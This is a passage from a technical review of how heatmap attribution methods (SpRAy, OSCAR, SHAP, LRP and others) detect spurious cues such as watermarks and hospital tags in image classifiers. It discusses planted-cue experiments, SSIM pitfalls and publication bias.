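Adding a patch lowered the original classifier's accuracy on malignant lesions by 69.5 points, so in a clinic it could miss most cancers photographed beside a colour chart. The retrained classifier lost 32.7 points, although it had no chance to learn that patches predict benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues filled the same areas with artificial skin and saw no comparable loss, so the loss came from the patch itself, not from hiding the skin beneath it. They suggest that the retrained classifier may misclassify these images because its training data contained nothing like the patches. If the original classifier was equally prone to this error, the learned link between patches and benign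 lesions would account for about 37 of its 69.5 lost points.

The removal test is easier to interpret, but it may understate reliance. The original classifier correctly classified 53.7% of the benign images that never had a patch, compared with 78.8% of those whose patch had been removed. The images with patches may simply show more obviously benign lesions.

These patches are large, bright and absent from every malignant image, so people could suspect them without a heatmap. Nauta and colleagues see an advantage in their method because users don't have to examine many individual maps. The method works only if someone can identify the cue and separate it from the rest of the image.

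### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

Finding the horse watermark from individual maps took a lot of expert time. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which sorts the maps into groups so that a person only has to inspect a few examples from each. It works in five steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class, such as all the horse pictures.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, which removes fine detail and makes them comparable.
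3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and record the strengths of the links in a matrix W.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the matrix L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix holding the total link strength of each map. The number of eigenvalues close to zero indicates the number of groups.
5. Assign the maps to groups and inspect the images in each one.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose there are six maps, three highlighting a horse and three highlighting a tag. Each map has links of strength 1 to the other two in its group, and there are no links between the groups. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros indicate two groups. If one horse map also has a weak link of 0.1 to one tag map, the second eigenvalue rises to about 0.06, but the large jump from 0.06 to 3 still indicates two groups.

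SpRAy sorted the heatmaps of the real horse pictures into four groups. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used fences and other objects found at riding events. In the other two, it used the source tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other. The tag presumably formed two groups because its position after resizing depended on the shape of the picture. One cue can therefore form more than one group, and a cue that appears in a different place in every picture might not form a group.

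Lapuschkin and colleagues predicted that the Fisher vector classifier would probably fail to detect horses in real-world pictures. But it used riders and fences as well as the watermark, so it might still recognise many horses at riding events.

In SpRAy, a person makes the final judgement and also chooses how to group and display the maps. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, which repeats the horse analysis with newer tools, notes that some choices are more informative than others, depending on the problem. Trying several is sensible when exploring a dataset, but someone who tries enough of them may find a suspicious-looking group by chance, so the group still needs a test like the edited horse pictures. A review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, describes a method called Class Artifact Compensation, which is meant to correct the model once someone has identified a spurious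 cue.

### From network features to new test images

Two projects used heatmaps to search for spurious features across ImageNet. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi examined the features in a network's last layer before the class scores. For each class, they selected the five features that contributed most to the score. They showed crowd workers the images that most strongly activated each feature, with heatmaps of where it responded. The workers judged whether the highlighted part was core, meaning part of the object, or spurious.

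The heatmaps for these features then served as masks on further images. The resulting dataset marks core and spurious regions in about 52,000 images from 232 classes. Researchers can add noise to these regions and measure the fall in accuracy, as in the tests on objects and backgrounds. This measures the model's response directly, but the heatmaps determine where the noise goes. If a mask misses part of a cue, the test will underestimate the model's reliance on it.

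In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus and colleagues removed the heatmap from the measurement. They began with the score for class k, which is a weighted sum of the last-layer features φⱼ plus a constant:

f_k(x) = Σⱼ w_kj φⱼ(x) + b_k

Features are often correlated, so they applied principal component analysis to the products w_kj φⱼ(x) over the training images of the class. This splits the score into components that each add a known amount. For each component, people looked at the images where it added the most to the score, along with heatmaps, and marked the component if it responded to something other than the object.

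Neuhaus and colleagues then built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Each photograph shows the cue without the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird or graffiti with no freight car. They measure how well the model's probability for the class separates these photographs from pictures that do show the object. A model scores badly if it often gives a bird feeder alone as high a hummingbird probability as an actual hummingbird.

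This test works on any ImageNet classifier, even if nobody has seen its heatmaps. It shows whether the cue alone is enough to produce the prediction, but a model might pass or fail for different reasons when the object is also visible.

It is unclear how much the heatmaps contributed to either project. People saw the most strongly activating images as well as the maps, and if every image contains a bird feeder, the feeder may be obvious without highlighting. Comparing people who see the maps with people who don't would help answer this.

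### OSCAR

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, proposed a statistical test based on the heatmaps of a whole test set. Their method, OSCAR, checks for cues related to a known attribute, such as a patient's sex, and uses three models:

- The test model is the one being audited.
- The reference model performs the same task, with training data balanced by the attribute.
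- The attribute model uses the same balanced images to predict the attribute itself.

If the test model relies on signs of a patient's sex, its heatmaps should resemble those of the attribute model. Some resemblance is normal, since all three models may use the middle of the image, so OSCAR measures the resemblance that remains after accounting for the reference model.

For every test image, OSCAR computes a heatmap from each model, divides it into regions and averages the scores within each region. It ranks the regions from most to least important, then takes each region's median rank across all the images. This gives one list of ranks per model. The main statistic is the partial correlation between the lists of the test model (T) and the attribute model (A), controlling for the reference model (R):

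ρ = (r_TA − r_TR · r_AR) / √((1 − r_TR²)(1 − r_AR²))

r_TA is the ordinary correlation between the lists of T and A, and the other terms are defined the same way. Suppose r_TA is 0.72, which looks suspicious. If r_TR is 0.9 and r_AR is 0.8, their product is also 0.72 and the partial correlation is zero, so the reference model accounts for the whole resemblance. If r_TR is instead 0.3 and r_AR is 0.2, the partial correlation is 0.71.

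To test significance, OSCAR shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as strong as the original. It also resamples the test images 10,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval, and maps how much each region contributes to the correlation.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour and gender in CelebA, on fluid around the lungs and sex in CheXpert chest X-rays, and on Alzheimer's disease and sex in ADNI brain scans. For CelebA and CheXpert, they trained the test model on 10,000 images, only 50 of which broke the link between attribute and label. The partial correlations were high for every way of dividing the images into regions.

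| Dataset | ResNet-50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| CheXpert | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| ADNI | 0.89 | Not tested |

A link this strong is easy to detect, so Achara and colleagues also tested weaker ones by raising the share of exceptions in steps to 40% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, as expected if the models relied less on the attribute. On CheXpert the correlation fell towards zero, but on CelebA it became negative. Reliance can't be negative, so the correlation is not a simple scale of reliance. It still tracked the change better than a probe, which could recover the attribute about equally well from models trained with few exceptions and from those trained on balanced data.

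Achara and colleagues also used the contribution maps to weaken the suspect regions inside the CelebA ResNet-50 and strengthen the regions associated with the task. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. With shuffled maps it averaged 21.1%, so the gain depended on the locations in the maps. On CheXpert, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and lowered it from 34.6% to 33.4% for the other. The signs of sex in a chest X-ray may be too widely spread, or too close to the signs of disease, for this correction to work well.

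### What OSCAR costs

OSCAR requires two additional models, attribute labels for the images, and enough unusual cases to balance the training data. Enough unusual cases can be hard to find. Achara and colleagues, for example, wanted 2,500 training images from each CelebA group but had only 1,374 of blond men. The images must also be roughly aligned, so that the same region shows the same part of the face or body in every image.

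Anyone with attribute labels and a balanced test set can calculate worst-group accuracy directly. Before calculating the correlations, Achara and colleagues do this to establish that their test models have a problem. In their experiments, OSCAR therefore helps locate the problem but doesn't replace worst-group accuracy.

The p-values are also probably too small, because the test shuffles regions as though they were independent. Neighbouring regions share much of their information, since Grad-CAM's grid for a ResNet-50 has only 49 cells, while some of these experiments use 256 regions. Resampling the images doesn't have this problem.

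### What averaging over a dataset hides

A median over all images can hide a cue that matters in only some of them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates OSCAR's correlations separately for each image. Every image gets a shortcut map, showing where the test model resembles the attribute model, and a task map, showing where it resembles the reference model. An algorithm then sorts the pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns, called shortcut groups. An image can belong partly to several groups.

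The method revealed differences that a single map for each dataset would hide. In one CelebA group, nine of the ten most typical images showed men, eight showed blond people, and the model misclassified nine. In CheXpert, the most typical images ranged from all women in one group to all men in another. Many CheXpert shortcut maps highlighted the breast shadow or areas below the lungs.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues tested whether the groups helped to find errors by calculating each group's error rate on half of the test images and using it to predict which of the remaining images were risky. They repeated this on five datasets with two types of network. The riskiest 20% of images contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors, compared with 20% for a random selection.

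A simpler score did even better in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and network. It measured only how closely the test model's heatmap agreed with the reference model's, after controlling for the attribute model. Agreement with the attribute model predicted errors much less well. On the tissue and skin-lesion datasets, the 20% of images with the strongest agreement contained only 17% to 21% of the errors, which is no better than chance. A heatmap that differs from the reference model's is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't show that the suspected attribute caused the error.

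The next experiment covered an eighth of each image and measured the change in the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups. If the shortcut maps mark the spurious feature, covering the marked regions should narrow the gap. The table shows the changes for three of the datasets, in percentage points. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue, and its spurious feature is the hospital each image came from.

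| ResNet-50 | Gap before | Shortcut regions covered | Task regions covered | Random regions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 41.4 | −5.9 | +5.4 | −5.7 |
| Waterbirds | 24.2 | +1.7 | +58.8 | +35.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 39.8 | +9.7 | +14.6 | +1.9 |

Covering the shortcut regions narrowed the gap in only three of the ten combinations. One was the CheXpert network in the table, where covering random regions narrowed it about as much. The task maps did better, since covering the regions they marked usually damaged performance. For Waterbirds, the likely explanation is that covering an eighth of the picture leaves most of the water visible. Achara, Manickam and colleagues add that covered images differ from the training data, and they don't consider the test conclusive.

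Changing the networks' internal activations gave better results. In all ten combinations, turning down the shortcut regions and turning up the task regions narrowed the gap more with group maps than with a single map for the dataset, so averaging over the whole dataset loses useful information. The largest improvement with group maps was 12.8 points, for a vision transformer on CheXpert, compared with 5.4 points for the dataset map.

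The maps are easy to misread because a region's contribution is positive whether both models rank it higher than expected or both rank it lower. A bright region in a shortcut map may therefore be one that both models use unusually little. The images selected as riskiest also vary between training runs. When Achara, Manickam and colleagues retrained all three models, only 26% to 53% of these images stayed the same.

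### The cases that get published

Researchers publish a heatmap when it shows something interesting. They rarely write case studies about a map that highlights the lungs for a pneumonia detector that works as intended, or about a suspicious map that turns out to be a false alarm. The published cases therefore show that heatmaps can reveal a shortcut that the classifier really uses, but not how often they do.

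Suppose researchers inspect 100 classifiers, 20 of which rely on a spurious feature. The heatmaps highlight that feature in 16 of the 20, but they also highlight a harmless feature in 24 of the other 80, so only 16 of the 40 suspicious heatmaps (40%) correctly identify a spurious feature. If the researchers publish only the cases that a removal test confirms, readers will see the 16 successes but not the 24 false alarms or the 4 spurious features that the heatmaps missed.

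Individual studies also select which heatmaps to examine or show. Harkness and colleagues examined maps for correct positive predictions by their best detector, which leaves out the maps for its mistakes. For each model, Achara, Manickam and colleagues illustrated the two of eight shortcut groups whose most typical images had the highest error rates. That is a reasonable way to show what the method can find, but the other groups may look less meaningful.

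The ImageNet projects are less vulnerable to this problem because they examined features according to a fixed rule, whether or not the maps looked suspicious. But they can't count cues that their features didn't capture or their human judges overlooked. To estimate how often heatmaps miss a cue or falsely indicate one, researchers need models whose reliance on spurious cues is already known.

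## Experiments with cues planted in the training images

Experimenters can plant a cue in the training images to create a classifier that is known to rely on it. For example, they might paste a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray of a child before puberty and train a network to estimate age from the X-rays. They then confirm numerically that the network relies on the tag, usually by adding it to other X-rays and counting how many predictions change. Finally, they compute heatmaps and check whether the tag stands out.

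They also need a network that doesn't rely on the tag, because a method that highlighted every tag would otherwise look perfect. Two networks and two kinds of image give four cases:

| | X-ray with the tag | X-ray without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the tag | Heatmap should highlight the tag | Heatmap has no tag to highlight |
| Network does not rely on the tag | Highlighting the tag is a false alarm | Heatmap should show what a sound network uses |

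Published experiments cover different cases, and some have reached opposite conclusions about whether heatmaps work.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) trained a network on images in which every bird was on a sky background and every dog was in a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on test images that showed only sky or bamboo. The paper computed heatmaps for 190 images with 15 attribution methods and compared each heatmap with two masks, using SSIM, the patch-by-patch similarity measure from the randomisation checks. The first mask fills the background evenly and leaves the animal blank. The second weights the first by the method's own heatmap of the background alone. The table shows seven of the methods.

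| Method | Similarity to even mask | Similarity to weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

A random map scored almost zero, and all 15 methods scored at least 0.78 on the weighted mask. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heatmaps can reveal a spurious background.

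Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad came last on the even mask and first on the weighted one. Squares and variances exaggerate the difference between strong and weak pixels, so these maps are probably too patchy to match an evenly filled background. The weighted mask avoids this problem but is produced by the method under test. It mainly checks whether the map of the background stays the same when an animal appears in front of it, and an edge filter might pass that check too.

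In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection. They trained a network on the same dataset and found that it was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone, and on both together. The 97% therefore shows that the background is enough for a correct prediction, not that the network ignores the animal. A heatmap that assigned some importance to the dog could be right, yet scoring it against either mask would count it as wrong. They also point out that a background with a dog-shaped hole still shows the dog's outline.

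### Labels that only the cue can predict

Zhou and colleagues solved the first problem by making the original labels useless. They keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the cue according to the new label. A classifier that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

When r = 0.5, both labels are equally likely whatever the original picture shows. If a network still scores above 95%, almost all of its accuracy must depend on the cue.

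A network can also use the absence of a cue. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. The network could then classify an image as negative because the top is empty, and a heatmap that highlighted the empty top would be correct. The target region therefore includes every place where a cue could appear in either class. The measure is the attribution share of that region, calculated from absolute scores.

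Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species, using images that contained one of five cues: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a colour-shifted stripe, a noisy stripe or a watermark. About 70 of the networks scored above 95% accuracy, and for these, close to 100% of the attribution should have fallen within the target region. None of the five attribution methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came close consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%. The target region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would score about 40%, and SHAP's average was roughly halfway between that and a perfect score.

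The expected 100% is probably too strict for some cues. To recognise a darkened centre, a network may need to compare it with the surroundings, which show how bright the whole photograph is. The surroundings then help the prediction even though they don't predict the label on their own, like the background in the example of pale and dark birds. Features outside the region can therefore contribute to the high accuracy when combined with features inside it, although Zhou and colleagues write that they cannot. This is less of a problem for a watermark, which a network can recognise without using the rest of the image.

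Heatmaps often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence led to the prediction. A likely reason is that the network responds to the watermark when it is present and otherwise predicts the negative class by default. Methods such as LIME can hide a watermark but can't easily add one. Someone who inspected only negative predictions could therefore misunderstand what caused them.

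Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible each cue was, for example by changing the height of the watermark's text from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP gave larger watermarks a larger share of the attribution. The other combinations of method and cue showed no consistent trend. This is a drawback for auditors, who need heatmaps most for the cues they are least likely to notice themselves.

### When the object also predicts the label

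Real classifiers usually have valid features to use as well as the cue. Zhou and colleagues imitated this by raising r from 0.5 to 1 in steps, which made the bird an increasingly good guide to the label. No single attribution share is then correct, but Shapley values give a range. Let p be the network's accuracy on the full image and a its accuracy when it can use only the original picture. The cue's share of the accuracy above chance is

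(2p − 0.5 − a) / (2p − 1)

Since a can't exceed r, the cue's share of the credit should be at least 1.5 − r for a network with perfect accuracy. If 80% of the labels are unchanged, for example, its share should be at least 70%.

Across 120 networks, the share that SHAP assigned to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected. Gradient maps followed the predicted range only on images that contained the watermark. For the other cues, even SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, showed no such trend. This may be because the range concerns accuracy across a dataset, while a SHAP map divides up the class score of one image. A share outside the range is therefore weaker evidence against a heatmap than a low share at r = 0.5.

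As a network trains, any gain in accuracy at r = 0.5 must come from greater reliance on the cue. SHAP's share for watermarks rose with accuracy, but the trend was weak or noisy for most other combinations of method and cue.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues extended their experiments to images without the cue and to networks that did not rely on it. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The planted cue was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the tag appeared only in the pre-puberty class.

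They trained five networks for each condition, used the spurious score to confirm which were spurious (above 0.85) and which were normal (below 0.1), and compared heatmaps in four ways, again using SSIM:

- **Known-cue measure:** the similarity between a spurious network's heatmap of an image with the cue and a mask of the cue. A high value is good.
- **Cause-for-concern measure:** the similarity between the heatmaps of a spurious and a normal network for the same image without the cue. A high value means that an auditor with only such images would probably notice nothing wrong.
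- **False-alarm measure:** the same comparison for an image with the cue. A high value means that the heatmap hardly depends on whether the network relies on the cue.
- **False-alarm similarity to the cue mask:** the similarity between a normal network's heatmap of an image with the cue and the mask. A high value means that the heatmap highlights a cue the network doesn't use.

The table gives the results for hand X-rays with the tag as the cue.

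| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| False alarm, against the cue mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| False alarm, between networks | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps of normal networks also resemble the mask, with similarities only 0.09 to 0.21 lower than those in the first row, so the first row alone makes the methods look better than they are. Guided backpropagation has the highest known-cue score and also the highest false-alarm scores, as expected from a method that highlights sharp edges whatever the network has learned.

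The difference was even smaller for the other images. On knee X-rays, SmoothGrad scored 0.49 for spurious networks and 0.48 for normal ones. On dog photographs, gradient maps matched the tag's mask slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted in one of these maps would have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it.

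Stripes gave similar results to tags, but blur did not. On hand X-rays, the known-cue similarity for blur was between 0.13 and 0.21, and across all three datasets it never exceeded 0.35. A blurred background has few edges, so these methods may have little to highlight. Another table in the paper's appendix lists higher similarities, from 0.49 to 0.92, for a network that relied on blur, but the main text supports the lower figures.

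### The missing comparison between normal networks

Adebayo and colleagues concluded from the cause-for-concern measure that heatmaps cannot conclusively reveal an unknown cue. The similarity of 0.75 for guided backpropagation supports this conclusion. For the other three methods, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the scale they used, so the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks looked quite different even though the images contained no tag.

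This difference could be a warning sign or noise. Two normal networks that start from different random weights can also produce different heatmaps, and Adebayo and colleagues don't report how similar those would be. A similarity of 0.37 would be strong evidence that something had changed if two normal networks typically scored 0.80, but it would not be evidence about the tag if they typically scored 0.38.

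Even a strong signal would have limited use, because an auditor usually has no normal network to compare with the one being audited. The auditor also couldn't tell from a strange heatmap of an untagged X-ray that the problem is a tag.

### SSIM as a yardstick

Adebayo and colleagues count an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They justify this scale by noting that two images of random noise score below 0.00023 and that even natural images score below 0.005. By that standard, a score of 0.5 is far above chance.

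In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) obtained very different values. They drew artificial heatmaps, some ideal and some random, for a task with simple shapes and a planted stripe. The ideal maps highlighted exactly what each network should use, and the random maps were pure noise.

| Artificial heatmaps | Known cue | Cause for concern | False alarm |
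|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Ideal with added noise | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Random | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Random maps scored almost as well as perfect ones on the known-cue measure. Two ideal maps had a similarity of 0.990 on the false-alarm measure, even though one highlighted only the stripe and the other only the shape. Both maps were mostly blank, and SSIM counts two blank patches as identical.

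Noise can score nearly 0 in one study and nearly 1 in another because of the constants in the SSIM formula. Take two unrelated patches of noise, each with a mean of zero and a variance of v. Their covariance is about zero, so the formula reduces to

SSIM = C₂ / (2v + C₂)

The similarity is about 0.05 when v is ten times C₂ and 0.98 when v is a hundredth of C₂. Multiplying both heatmaps by a small number can therefore make unrelated noise score as a near-perfect match. Differences in scaling may explain the gap between the two studies, though neither tested this.

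SSIM values are thus hard to compare across studies, and even within one study a value such as 0.65 is hard to interpret on its own. The difference between the values for spurious and normal networks is more informative than either value, provided that the maps are scaled the same way. Zhou and colleagues' attribution share has a clearer baseline, since a random map's score is about equal to the fraction of the image that the region covers.

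### Three cues in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, studied networks that detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert X-rays. As a cue, they planted a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting shape that covered part of the lower edge. Each resembles something that can appear in real X-rays. They added the cue to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the training images with an enlarged heart and to none of the others.

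The test images contained the cue in the same proportion as the training images. As the proportion rose, the networks' measured performance improved, and at 100% it was almost perfect. As with other test sets that match the training data, these results did not show that the networks relied on the cue.

Sun and colleagues defined two measures. The first, confounder sensitivity, checks whether a heatmap highlights the cue:

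sensitivity = cue pixels among the 10% of pixels with the highest scores / all cue pixels

Suppose an image has 50,000 pixels and a tag covers 1,000 of them. If 800 of the tag's pixels are among the 5,000 highest-scoring pixels (the top 10%), the sensitivity is 0.8. A random map would score about 0.1. Scores for cues of very different sizes are not directly comparable. For example, a cue that covered 20% of the image could score at most 0.5, because only half of it would fit into the top 10%.

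The second measure, explanation correlation, compares an image's heatmaps with the cue (A) and without it (B). In its usual form it is

correlation = Σ (Aᵢ − Ā)(Bᵢ − B̄) / √(Σ (Aᵢ − Ā)² · Σ (Bᵢ − B̄)²)

where Ā and B̄ are the average scores. If adding the cue changes the prediction, the heatmap should change as well, so a low value is good.

Sun and colleagues tested five explanation methods on a ResNet-50: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which generates altered versions of the image. They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier that produces a map for each disease and bases its prediction on those maps. SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP highlighted the tag extremely well but the bright lines poorly. Attri-Net had the most balanced results, and in the example images it was the only method that highlighted the lines in a way people could easily interpret.

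However, Attri-Net is a different classifier, so its maps can't show what an existing ResNet-50 relies on. An auditor checking a finished network would have to use SHAP or one of the other methods.

Guided backpropagation had a similar sensitivity whether the cue appeared in none or most of the training images with an enlarged heart. An auditor could not have used it to tell these networks apart, which fits its high false-alarm scores on hand X-rays.

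### Scoring only the images whose prediction changes

Sun and colleagues calculated both measures only on images whose prediction changed when they added or removed the cue, using up to 100 images per test. This strengthens their design because it establishes reliance on the cue for each image. A network that generally relies on a tag may still recognise a very enlarged heart without it, and a heatmap of that image could reasonably highlight the heart.

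The same rule complicates the results for networks trained without the cue. Sun and colleagues expect a good method to have a sensitivity of zero for these networks. But they score only images where adding the cue changed the prediction, perhaps because it covered something important or the case was borderline. Highlighting the cue in such an image would be correct, even though the network never learned to link the cue to the disease. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore reflect a real effect of the cue on the prediction.

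The rule also meant that Sun and colleagues could not score the heatmaps for some cues when the training proportion was 100%, because no image's prediction changed.

### Information that a trained classifier can extract

Cardozo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps contain any information about reliance, even if people can't see it. They added a small square, a stripe, or noise across the whole image to images from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They computed heatmaps with integrated gradients and trained a separate classifier to tell from a single heatmap which kind of network it came from. They trained this classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the remaining 30 of each kind.

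The explainer divergence score is the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell two sets of heatmaps apart, so guessing gives 50%. Cardozo and colleagues originally wanted to use the classifier's loss to estimate the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two sets differ. Their classifiers were rarely accurate enough for that estimate, so they reported accuracy instead.

| Heatmaps used | Square | Stripe | Noise |
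|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, all images | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| dSprites, other classes without the cue | 59.0% | 68.9% | 61.0% |
| 3dshapes, all images | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| 3dshapes, other classes without the cue | 100% | 99.7% | 98.4% |

The most surprising results are in the rows for other classes, where the images contained no cue and did not belong to the class that the cue predicted. The classifier identified the networks almost perfectly, even though Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the 3dshapes heatmaps that would alert a person. They did not test that judgement with users.

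The classifier also did better on the real heatmaps than it should have if they were correct. In the artificial example, the ideal heatmaps for these images were the same for both kinds of network, and the classifier did no better than chance. The real heatmaps must have differed in some other way. Training on images with a planted cue may change the texture or strength of the gradients everywhere, and the classifier could detect that change without detecting reliance on the cue. A third set of networks, trained on images in which the cue appeared at random, would help to separate the effect of relying on the cue from the effect of seeing it in training.

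The experiment shows that a network's heatmaps can retain information about its training, but an auditor could not easily apply the method to an unknown cue. The classifier learned from the heatmaps of 140 networks whose reliance on the cue was known, and the networks in the test had the same planted cue.

### Why the verdicts differ

In both studies, Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps tend to highlight a visible cue when the network relies on it and the image contains it. They found in the first study that heatmaps reveal a spurious background, but concluded in the second that heatmaps may be ineffective. The second conclusion was more negative mainly because that study also examined normal networks and images without the cue.

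| Experiment | Heatmaps of images without the cue? | Comparison with networks that don't rely on it? | Verdict on heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | No | No | Can reveal a spurious background |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | No | Doubtful, with SHAP the best |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Ineffective for unknown cues |
| Cardozo and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Informative, but often not to people |
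| Sun and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Yes | SHAP and Attri-Net suitable |

The studies also tested different methods. Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study included neither SHAP nor LIME, so it doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' recommendation of SHAP. "SHAP" also covers several procedures, and a good result for one doesn't necessarily apply to another. The 2020 study used a version that fits a simple model to altered images, Zhou and colleagues used one based on gradients, and Sun and colleagues used one that divides the image into regions.

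The ranking of attribution methods can also depend on the classifier. Kuturin and colleagues compared methods on two versions of a detector of AI-generated images and concluded that a ranking is specific to the detector under study. A method that did well on pictures of birds may therefore not be a good choice for a hospital's image classifier.

### Size, shape and visibility

Sun and colleagues suggest that SHAP succeeds with tags because a small tag can fit inside one of the regions that SHAP switches on and off, so SHAP can assign it all the credit at once. Their explanation covers only tags, but similar reasoning would account for SHAP's trouble with long thin lines, which cross many regions that each also contain ordinary parts of the X-ray.

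A network can also detect cues that people can't easily see. Achara and colleagues note that networks can predict sex and race from brain scans, although clinicians generally can't identify the features involved. Even a perfectly accurate heatmap of such a feature might look like a normal map of the brain.

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, trained networks to tell horses from zebras after adding watermarks with varying text to random corners of some zebra pictures. A segmentation model outlined 12 named parts of each image, such as the eyes, the mane and the watermark. For each part, Hinns and Martens averaged the LRP scores of its pixels, took the absolute value and ranked the results. Grouping scores by part name avoids a weakness of SpRAy, which could put the same watermark into different groups depending on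 which corner it was in.

The watermark ranked clearly among the influential parts once about 15% of the zebra training images contained it. Accuracy barely differed between test images with and without watermarks until the proportion passed 25%. The difference then grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points, by which time the network was using only the watermark. The heatmaps therefore revealed the watermark's influence at a lower proportion than accuracy did. Hinns and Martens did not compare the heatmaps with the drop in class score when the watermark is removed, a measure that can also detect effects too small to change a prediction.

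The ranking favours small cues because it uses the average score per pixel. In one summary, the watermark averaged 0.0135 per pixel and the mane 0.0051. If the mane covered three times as many pixels as the watermark, its total score would be about 13% higher. The watermark's high rank shows that its pixels were unusually influential, but not that the network relied on the watermark more than on the mane.

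### Known and unknown cues

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which cue to look for when they scored the heatmaps. Hinns and Martens included the watermark in their list of parts, and Sun and colleagues counted the highlighted pixels inside the cue. These scores show whether the heatmaps highlight the cue, but an auditor who doesn't suspect the cue also has to choose images that contain it and notice it in the heatmaps.

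Automatic searches have had mixed success. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats each one as a possible cue. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples they tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used SpRAy to group heatmaps of lymph-node images in which the hospital predicted the class. The intended cue was a difference in colour between hospitals, but SpRAy picked out a few images with a black bar across them. On CelebA, it often grouped pictures by background colour instead of gender.

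These results aren't simply false alarms, because the black bar appeared in only one class of the sample and so did predict the label. Background colour may have predicted it too. But the experimenters couldn't use the groups to correct the networks, because the groups matched the intended cues too poorly. An auditor who found the black bar might stop searching and miss the more common problem.

If no available test image contains the cue, the auditor may have to search the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, which described the coloured patch on sheep pictures, also traced wrong predictions back to individual training images. Its maps highlighted the patch in those images and assigned it more importance as the network relied on it more. This method requires access to the training data.

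Once someone has named a cue, it can be tested without a heatmap. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that links images with text to find pictures of the named feature and the region where it appears. The method then hides that region and records how far the class probability falls. This is a removal test with automatic masks, and it needs no access to the classifier's internals. Tokas and colleagues checked the results mainly against another set of masked images, and they acknowledge that part of the agreement comes from using nearly the same procedure twice.

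### Measuring false alarms before an audit

Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps highlight watermarks whether or not they predict the class. They also tested networks trained without any watermark. When they showed these networks watermarked images, the watermark was clearly visible in the maps of all five attribution methods. Some of the maps also resembled the output of an edge filter. These networks could not have learned to link the watermark to a class, so its prominence in their heatmaps is not evidence of a learned shortcut.

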